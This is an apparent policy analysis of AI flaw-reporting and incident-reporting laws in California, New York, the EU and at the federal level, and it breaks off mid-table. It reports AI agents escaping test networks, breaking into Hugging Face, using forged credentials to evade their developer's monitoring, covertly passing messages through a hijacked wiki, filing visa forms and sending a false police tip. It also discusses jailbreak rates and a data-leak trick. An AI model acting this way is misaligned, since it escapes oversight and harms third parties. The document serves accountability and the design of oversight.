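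Public pressure seems to work on AI developers at least sometimes, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But in that case OpenAI could go back to an earlier version. Doing so would not stop the letter trick if every earlier version had learned the same addresses.

### Why voluntary channels fall short

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) write in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that "no amount of pre-deployment testing can anticipate all potential issues". They note that most testing is in English and that testers tend to examine a model apart from the products and people it will work with. They also want developers to track what testers find, rank it by risk, reduce the risk and check that the fix causes no new problems. Otherwise, they argue, red teaming is just for show. Two of the three work with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which has an interest in better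 reporting, but their point applies even more to outsiders, because a company can leave outsiders' findings unread.

Another argument concerns flaws that transfer between models. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected developers. Competition makes this worse, because a company that passes on a report about the letter trick spends staff time improving its rivals' products and gets nothing back unless they do the same. A law could make the exchange mutual. This argument supports a duty to warn but offers little support for the other steps.

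The strongest argument for requiring developers to accept and act on flaw reports is that flaws can hurt people who aren't their customers. Bug bounties show that companies voluntarily accept mostly reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers. Someone whose address a chatbot gives away may never have used it, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. A law could require reporting channels to cover harm to anyone affected.

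A duty to accept reports would also make it harder for a company to use ignorance as a defense. A company that does not read flaw reports can say it did not know about a flaw. If the law required it to acknowledge and assess reports, failing to read one would be a violation, and any report it did read would be evidence of what it knew and when.

### Flaws without a complete fix or a clear definition

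Developers can fairly object that a duty to fix flaws would sometimes be impossible to meet, since the practical repairs for a flaw like the letter trick only make it rarer. The federal directive avoids this problem by having agencies set target times and keep the finder informed. Finders seem willing to accept this. In a US government survey that CISA cites, more than nine in ten researchers wanted some deadline for repairs, but among those who expected a timeline, only 18% thought vendors should stick to it whatever the circumstances of a particular bug. Majumdar and colleagues also accept that organizations need not address every risk testers identify.

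A workable rule would let the developer choose between a repair, a partial safeguard and a reasoned refusal. Refusing takes the least work, so many companies might send the same refusal to everyone who reports a flaw. A regulator could make that harder by requiring the company to state how often the flaw appeared when it received the report and how often it appears now. The person who reported the flaw could then check the answer.

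The vagueness of "flaw" is a more serious objection. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues concede that defining a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior" and that others may dispute their choices. A broad definition does little harm if developers only have to read and assess reports, but it is much riskier if they can be fined for failing to fix something. Lawmakers could require developers to assess reports of any flaw but to fix or explain only flaws on a shorter list, such as leaks of personal data, physical danger and security breaches. GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have been on the shorter list, but OpenAI would still have had to assess reports of it.

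Regulators could instead hold each developer to its own published policies. That would spare the government from deciding what a model should do, but it would also reward companies for promising less, as SB 53 already does with safety frameworks.

### Floods of reports, attackers and small developers

AI systems can now find vulnerabilities and write convincing reports about them cheaply. When CISA issued its patching directive in June, it cited AI's effect on the number of known vulnerabilities and the shrinking time for repairs, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The directive tells agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities first and defer the rest. An AI law would need a similar ranking, because anyone could easily waste a company's time with reports if the company had a legal duty to assess every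 one.

The law could start the deadline only when a report is complete, with the model, the date, the exact requests, and the number of attempts and successes. CISA already tells agencies that they need not answer obvious spam. It also notes that paying for reports may attract more low-quality ones, but a legal duty would not have to include payment. Checking a complete report can take a developer fairly little work, since a program can send the letter 3,000 times overnight, although someone still has to judge what the results mean. The objection is a good reason to avoid very short deadlines, but it doesn't justify letting companies close the channel.

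Disclosure may also help attackers. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research on the release of exploit code, which is software that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In about nine of the 15 months studied, attackers exploited vulnerabilities at a higher rate than defenders patched them, partly because some companies don't or can't install patches in time. This is an argument against publishing flaws too early, but it has little bearing on private reports. A flaw in a hosted AI model can safely be published soon after an effective fix, but publication may never be safe for people who keep using an old copy of a downloadable model.

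Warning other developers carries a smaller version of the same risk, since any recipient might leak the method. An AI law could borrow a safeguard from the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the European Commission, the national response team that first receives a report can, in exceptional cases, delay sharing it with teams in other countries on cybersecurity grounds.

Small developers have fewer people to read reports. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that even their own system may favor large organizations, which can afford to connect it to their software. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour warning deadline. It imposes no fines on "stewards," its term for nonmanufacturing organizations that support open-source projects.

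An AI law could instead copy California's revenue threshold of $500 million, but that would exempt many of the companies with the worst record. Piao and colleagues found that companies providing models lacked a reporting channel far less often than AI companies as a whole. A more sensible law would require a contact address and an acknowledgment from everyone, and reserve deadlines and warnings for large developers.

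For models that anyone can download, the law must also specify who is responsible for responding to flaw reports. The EU guidance that Orrick describes assigns responsibility for open-source software to whoever publishes it and controls its releases, not to everyone who contributed code. The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to repair existing copies, but it could still assess the letter trick, correct the next version and warn the companies that had built products on the current one.

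### Three reports under the same law

Suppose a law contained all five steps, and a developer received three reports in one week.

The first is the researcher's report on the letter trick. She sent the letter 4,000 times with her own name and received her home address four times. An engineer can repeat the test with the names of consenting colleagues and easily check whether an address is correct. The company's own policy forbids the disclosure. EU data protection law already lets people demand that companies erase their personal data in many circumstances, so a duty to act here would not be radical.

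The company adds a filter and repeats the test. If the address now appears once in 50,000 attempts, a stalker would need so many requests that monitoring should catch him. The company could report the rates before and after the fix to the researcher, and warn other developers about the method without including anyone's address. It could publish an account of the flaw once those developers had added filters too. The company's duty is clear at every step, as long as the law accepts a large reduction in the rate as a fix.

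The second report describes a jailbreak that gets the chatbot to explain how to make an explosive. It worked in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6%. An attacker needs only one success, and if each attempt is independent, 50 attempts give him about a 95% chance of getting one. The developer trains the model further and cuts the rate to 0.5%, so the attacker now needs about 600 attempts for the same chance. The two rates are more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether the flaw is fixed, and they also show how many more attempts the company's monitoring has a chance to detect.

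A month later, someone rewords the jailbreak and the rate returns to 6%. If the law treats this as a new flaw, the developer could face a new deadline for every variation. Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounties for a similar reason. If the law treats the first report as closed, the developer could comply by blocking one wording at a time. The developer should probably have to keep a single record for the whole family of jailbreaks and update the rate regularly. Warning competitors is worthwhile because jailbreaks often work on other developers' models, but publishing the exact wording could help people attack whichever developer is slowest to respond. The duty to accept, assess and warn works well for this report, but the duty to fix becomes a duty to keep working on the problem.

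In the third report, a user complains that the chatbot favors one political party. If the user sends a screenshot of one conversation, the developer can acknowledge it and ask for more evidence. A researcher might provide that evidence with 500 pairs of requests that differ only in the party named. If the chatbot refuses to write a campaign speech 9% of the time for one party and 2% for the other, the developer can assess the difference, and would have trouble defending it if it had promised to treat both parties alike.

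Most disputes about bias are harder to test. The chatbot might say that one party's tax plan would increase the deficit and that the other's would not. That answer could be biased or correct, and swapping the names would not settle the matter because the plans are different. Making the two answers more alike could make one of them false. A change that satisfies one complainant could also prompt a new complaint from the other side, and an organized campaign could send thousands of complaints.

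A regulator that could punish a developer for refusing to fix such a flaw would be deciding which political answers are acceptable. In the United States, an order to fix it would probably face a free-speech challenge. The law could still require the developer to assess the complaint against its published policy on political questions and to release the results of its paired tests so that critics could check them.

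## Incident reports to governments: triggers, deadlines and recipients

Developers send incident reports to governments, usually after something has already gone wrong, whereas flaw reports come to developers from outsiders. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formal notice to a designated authority about a "qualifying" event, as distinct from information sharing, which is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Lawmakers have mostly defined qualifying events narrowly. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout by an AI agent has yet clearly met California's standard, which New York and Illinois have largely copied.

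### The parts of a reporting rule

Suppose a developer is measuring an agent's hacking skills when the agent leaves the test network and shuts down a hospital's appointment system. Staff restore the system from a backup the next day. No patient is harmed, and the repairs cost $2 million.

A reporting rule must specify who has to report. The developer trained the model, but an outside laboratory may have tested it, and a hospital that uses it may notice an outage before either of them. Most of the new AI laws cover only developers that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model.

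The rule also needs a trigger, the event that makes a report compulsory. The trigger can be a type of harm, such as an injury, or a type of behavior, such as leaving a test network. The hospital case involved such behavior but very little harm.

The date a reporting deadline starts from can matter as much as its length. Suppose an AI agent shut down a system on March 1, the developer's monitors flagged something odd on March 20, and engineers confirmed the cause on April 2. A 15-day deadline could fall on March 16, April 4 or April 17, depending on which event starts the count. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. The state does not specify whether an unexplained alert is a discovery.

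The choice of recipient matters. Fischer and Presta recount that after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox.

Finally, the rule specifies what the report must contain. California requires the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not the cause or what the developer has done about it. Under the EU's rule for general-purpose models, developers must report possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a template that the European Commission has published for these reports. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

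### Five duties compared

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers that train models with over 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
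| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers | Essentially California's | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers | Essentially California's | 72 hours | Probably the state's emergency management agency | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
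| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | At most 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | August 2026 in the original act, later in practice if high-risk rules are delayed |

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, set a 72-hour deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Legislators later adopted a longer one. From January, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. The largest developers operate in all three states, so they will probably report within 72 hours in California too.

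A short deadline gives the authorities a chance to act but produces less detailed reports. Three days after the hospital outage, the developer might know only that its agent was involved. California allows but does not require developers to amend their reports when they learn more.

California also requires incident reports from every frontier developer, including those with revenue below $500 million, which don't have to publish a safety framework. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

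### What makes an incident "critical" in California

SB 53 gives "critical safety incident" four alternative meanings, three of which require harm that has already happened.

One trigger covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, the developer would not have to report it to California under this trigger until someone was hurt or killed. The injury might come months later, when the thieves use the model, and the developer might never hear of it. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, legislators added the injury condition in late amendments.

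Another meaning is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Of the three harm-based meanings, only this one can cover property damage without an injury, but the hospital's $2 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fall in share value does not count as property damage. It is less clear whether this meaning covers a case where someone builds a weapon with a model's help and injures 12 people. The law's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries describes the size of the risk, while this part of the definition requires only "harm" once the risk materializes, so a developer could argue either way.

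The law also covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". It does not define loss of control, and the injury need not be serious. If the agent had switched off a hospital elevator and someone had sprained a wrist, the developer would probably have to report it. A day without appointments would not qualify, whatever the financial loss. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary extends this part of the definition to major property damage, but the enacted text does not.

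The remaining meaning requires no injury and applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deceiving a customer or an outside evaluator would not be enough. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and usually has the only evidence.

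This is also the only part of the definition that excludes evaluations, and it excludes only those "designed to elicit this behavior". The test in the hospital example measured hacking, so the exclusion would not obviously apply. If the agent had falsified its activity logs to keep the monitors from stopping it, the developer might well have had to report that, even though the outage was exempt. The harm-based meanings contain no exception for testing, so an injury during an evaluation counts like any other.

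The 24-hour rule applies only when an event already counts as a critical safety incident under the statute and poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Fischer and Presta describe the rule more broadly, as covering "any accident" that poses such a risk. Most companies would surely call the police if they lost control of a model and expected it to hurt someone the next day, but the rule does not clearly require them to report that day unless the model has also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

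### Europe's two duties

The EU AI Act uses one definition of "serious incident" for two different duties. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticized.

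In the hospital example, the disruption was arguably serious but not irreversible, since the system was running again the next day. It is unclear whether $2 million in repairs counts as "serious harm to property". The definition also has a fundamental rights category, which California's lacks and which might cover the letter trick.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. The Act defines these by four kinds of harm, none of which mentions a break-in to a computer system or the theft of a model. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both include serious cybersecurity breaches anyway. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that neither document binds companies or courts, although together they are the most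 authoritative reading short of a court ruling. LawAI finds the Commission's reading compelling because the duty exists to reduce the gap between what developers and regulators know about systemic risks. That is a good argument about the law's purpose, but a developer contesting a penalty would point out that legislators could have added cybersecurity breaches to the list.

The code also replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The deadlines run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. A developer whose weights were stolen might therefore have to report the theft to the EU within five days but have no duty to report it to California.

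The act may not cover the hospital case, because the agent was still under test. MLex (2026) reported in September that the act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers and legal experts disagree about whether the exemption still applies when a model leaves a planned closed test and affects real systems, as it did in the attack on the hospital. It would be odd for the exemption to protect a developer more when its containment fails than when it openly tests in the real world, but the text does not settle the point.

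Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first. The provider must report to a national authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused harm, or that it is reasonably likely to have done so. It may file an incomplete report and add to it later. If triage software ranked a patient too low and the patient died, its provider would have at most ten days after learning of the incident to report it. A company whose general-purpose model powered the software might have to report separately to the AI Office under Article 55.

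Examples of an incident or malfunction in the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. These are reportable only if they lead to one of the four harms. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* calls the proposed template extensive and advises companies to keep their documentation up to date because the deadlines are short. A provider would have trouble reconstructing months of records in two days.

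Hunton says Article 73 takes effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for most of those systems. Article 73 can have little effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply.

### The federal government's demand

The United States has no general federal statute on AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists older laws that sometimes apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. That duty does not cover companies that have not yet sold shares to the public, although Anthropic filed in October for a stock market listing. All 50 states require notice when a data breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. If an AI agent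 copied patient records, for example, someone would probably have to notify the patients. But a company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

A House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would partly close this gap. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. The department would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Covering capabilities goes well beyond California's law, because a developer might have to report that a model can do something dangerous before it has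 done so. The bill's reach would depend on the Commerce Department, which would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers.

Leaving definitions for later has gone badly before. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition four years later.

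On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the leaders of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. They called this "not optional". The full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), cites no statute, does not define an incident, and does not specify what would happen to a company that does not disclose one. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

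The demand sets out what to report but specifies almost nothing about deadlines or recipients. It covers every AI company and, on a literal reading, every incident, however small. The hospital outage would certainly count. The task force has since begun to fill in the missing details. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force held its first formal meeting on October 15. It assigned Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, to build a system through which developers would warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. If the system includes jailbreaks, it will need some limit on which ones to report.

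By November 12 the task force was discussing national standards for incident reporting but had adopted none, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Members also discussed how operators in banking, energy and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share certain information about cyber threats is due to expire on December 11, 2026. The White House is demanding more voluntary warnings, some of which will become legally riskier if the law expires.

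The most careful federal definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the day after the task force's first meeting. It sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Another is to create channels through which outsiders can report control incidents. This is about the closest that federal guidance for AI developers comes to the reporting channel that the researcher with the letter trick needs.

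A control incident occurs when an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" break its operator's limits. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it "may or may not affect an external party". An agent could cause one without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorized payment or contacting a stranger on its own initiative. A near miss is an event that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident. If the agent had found a way out of the test network and a monitor had stopped it before it left, that might have been a near miss. But if the agent had already disabled a security measure on the way, the event could be a control incident even though the agent never reached the hospital.

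The guidance includes nearly everything that California leaves out, but it is optional. Under the guidance, companies should write their own scoring criteria until later work addresses severity, so two developers could reasonably grade the same escape differently.

### Whether federal law would override the states

PYMNTS's account of the Moran bill, which draws on a press release from his office, mentions no clause that would override state law. Without one, the bill's seven-day deadline would most likely apply alongside the states' deadlines, because a company can meet both. The hospital's developer might then have to report to the federal government but not to California. Congress could still add such a clause to this bill or another. Some members have wanted one for years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

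California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard need not report separately to California, but breaking that standard would violate California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that chose it, although few companies would have reason to swap California's narrow trigger for the much broader one in the agencies' guidance.

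No federal bill had become law by early December. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reported on December 2 that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules. Johnson also reported that Republicans complained the government was not enforcing the laws it already had.

### Narrow and broad triggers

A narrow trigger is easier to obey and enforce. People can usually tell whether somebody was injured, but engineers may disagree about whether an agent's action was "significant". A narrow trigger also keeps the number of reports down. If a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and break an operator's limits in one of every 100,000, a law that required a report each time would produce 100 reports a day from that company alone. An emergency agency that mostly deals with fires and earthquakes could not investigate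 them, and it could easily miss the few that mattered. Developers might also search less thoroughly for misbehavior if they had to report every instance they found.

These arguments justify some limit, but not one as strict as California's. Its legislature wrote in the act's findings that reports would help the state respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. A definition that mostly covers incidents only after someone is injured cannot do this well, because by then the capability has already emerged. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organization GovAI, notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, government evaluators and companies that the developers' agents breached. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps, since several jurisdictions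 already have reporting rules. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, drew a similar lesson from the breakout in July. Arnold, who directs US law and policy at LawAI, later argued at an event, according to LawAI, that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

Governments could broaden the trigger without listing every possible event by tying it to the developer's own safety claims. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that case, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify the government. If the case claimed that test agents could not reach the internet, an agent reaching it would count as an incident whether or not the agent touched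 the hospital. Apollo Research, the safety laboratory behind the proposal, compares defining an incident to the same task in a company's own cybersecurity, where too narrow a definition misses attacks, too wide a definition wastes the security team's time, and too complicated a definition gives attackers longer to do damage.

The approach handles new kinds of failure well, since nobody has to predict them. But a developer that makes few or vague claims would have little to report, and SB 53's safety frameworks have the same weakness. The developer would also have to write the case before training, not just before release, to cover breakouts like the one in July.

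People applying a broadly worded definition may still miss incidents if they lack what they need to recognize them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident should go to a higher authority, then applied them to ten real and constructed cases, ranging from cyberattacks and weapons to psychological harm and failures involving several agents. They found that the criteria depend on three layers of supporting infrastructure, beginning with agreed definitions, and identified design patterns that lead to incidents being systematically missed. Ten cases are too few to estimate how many incidents a real regime would miss, but they suggest that a legislature should test its definition on known incidents before passing it. Such a test takes an afternoon and would have exposed the gap in California's definition.

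A legislature can use more than one trigger. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers mandatory thresholds together with voluntary channels and near-miss reporting. A law could require a report within 72 hours whenever an agent enters a third party's system without permission, whatever the damage. The hospital outage would count, and the developer could not avoid reporting by disputing whether anyone was hurt. Developers could report the events they contained in a periodic count by type and severity. Large developers already send California regular summaries of their internal risk assessments, so the count would not need a new filing system, but agreeing on how to count events would be harder.

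### Open models and agents below the threshold

Changing the trigger would not help if the wrong companies had to report. Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argued in October that laws aimed at frontier models miss much of the danger from agents. New York's and California's laws cover models according to the resources used to train them. But a small model with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a large one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would instead base coverage on how much an agent can do on its own, where it operates and which tools it has. By their account, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

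Matias and Zhang's strongest example comes from the University of Toronto, where researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that adapted its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, the developer of the underlying model would probably learn about it from the news. A duty to report only the incidents that developers discover themselves would therefore require little of that company. For this reason, Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to span the supply chain, which could include businesses that host models, build agents with them or use those agents.

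They describe New York's law as including regular audits, which the amended version dropped, so part of their criticism may be about an earlier version. Their point about computing thresholds applies to both versions. SB 53 reflects a similar concern by encouraging developers to report incidents with smaller models, though it doesn't require them to. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but those recommendations are about which models and developers are at the frontier, and the worm ran on models well behind it.

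Europe already has a partial alternative. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies based on what a system is for, regardless of how much computing power went into it. A business that identifies a serious incident while using a high-risk system must inform the provider and the authorities, which is the kind of supply-chain duty Matias and Zhang propose. But this duty would not cover most personal agents, because managing someone's inbox is not a high-risk use under the act.

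The main difficulty with a wider reporting duty is the number of companies involved. Perhaps a few dozen developers train frontier models, while hundreds of thousands of businesses may use agents, and many would not recognize a reportable incident or know whose model had caused it. A florist whose ordering agent emails the wrong supplier should not have to report it to the state. Matias and Zhang also warn that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure to make reporting cheaper. A sensible extension would start with cloud companies that host open models and firms that sell agents able to spend money or control other computers. These companies are far fewer than the users, and they often have activity logs that the model's developer lacks.

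## How the reporting rules fared in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, took over an abandoned wiki, filed visa applications and sent a false tip to the police. California was the only US state with an incident reporting law in force for frontier developers, and that law does not clearly cover any of these events. The public learned of them from the developers, one of the victims and outside researchers.

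| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected party learned | When a government learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 10–13 | July 19; linked to Hugging Face on July 20 | Found the attack itself; learned of OpenAI's role by July 21 | European Commission, before OpenAI published | Attack on July 16, OpenAI's role on July 21 |
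| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | By October 9 | US government, by October 9 | Same notice | October 9 |
| Anthropic model sends false police tip | July | Late September | Philadelphia police, early October | Same notice | October 9 |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, during an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could hack, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's platform to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtaining some private data and internal credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on July 19, staff connected it to the attack the next day,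 and the company disclosed its role on July 21.

In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On July 5, the security team opened an incident after agents caused an outage. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered, so OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing.

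*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Two of the law's four definitions of "critical safety incident" require a death or injury. Neither applied, because nobody was hurt, although OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense.

The breach was also almost certainly too small to count as harm from a catastrophic risk. The law's definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but nothing OpenAI has described comes close to the thresholds for casualties or damage.

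The state's conclusion is most open to challenge under the remaining definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In the days after the breach, the agents used forged credentials inside OpenAI's own network, which a regulator could reasonably call deception. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not apply to a hacking test. OpenAI could reply that catastrophic risk had not materially increased because the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, although it has also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year was reportable. That view seems more accurate than concluding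 that none was.

Even if the law had applied, the public might have learned very little from it. Counting from the July 19 alert, OpenAI would have had until August 3 to report. It could have reported confidentially through the state's online portal, which both developers and members of the public can use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. OpenAI's voluntary announcement was public and came almost two weeks before that deadline.

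*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a European Commission official who said on July 31 that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public. If so, OpenAI reported within about a day of linking the attack to its models, well within the Code of Practice's five-day deadline.

The EU AI Act probably did not require this notice. Article 55 applies to models on the market, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI (2026) distinguished it from the "pre-release" model in its first announcement, so the Commission could argue that the Act covered at least one of the two. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, so both companies had a good reason to cooperate in July whatever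 the law required.

The first announcement left a lot out. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives within days demanded more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach on July 23. On July 28 OpenAI added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. It published its full technical report on August 26, the same day as an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Anyone running a similar test had to wait five weeks for a full account of what had gone wrong. Some of that delay was reasonable because OpenAI was still investigating and other companies had vulnerabilities to fix.

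### A wiki, a misconfigured test and other disclosures

Over two months in the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and made about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, although Reuters found that the company's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI then filed a report with the Commission, which will not say when it received the report. The date matters because the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay".

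It is also unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the wiki takeover. According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behavior. The company promised its own disclosure framework within weeks.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed breaches of their own within days of OpenAI's July announcement. In a follow-up, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of its models' work and identified four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One of them attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

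The test instructions told these models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected the test to the internet by mistake, and the models were not trying to escape. This makes the incidents hard to classify under the federal guidance on control incidents, which covers "significant uninstructed actions". A model that attacks a real website because its instructions described the site as a practice target has arguably done what it was told, even though the attack does the site's owner just as much harm.

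### Visa forms and a police tip

The incidents Anthropic disclosed on October 9 involved less technical skill and more contact with government. Hoefer recounts that a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

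In July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and contacted the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Nearly all of that delay passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, would have shortened it by a few days at most, and only better monitoring could have shortened it further.

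SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report either episode, because neither caused an injury or came near a catastrophe, and the models had misled outsiders rather than Anthropic. If officers had acted on the homicide tip and injured someone during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control causing bodily injury. The legal duty would then have depended on how the police responded, since the model's behavior and Anthropic's mistakes would have been the same.

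The table applies three definitions to the incidents. The middle column uses wording proposed by OpenAI, which asked California in August to amend SB 53.

| Incident | SB 53 as it stands | OpenAI's proposed addition | Control incident in the federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| German wiki | No | Probably not | Probably |
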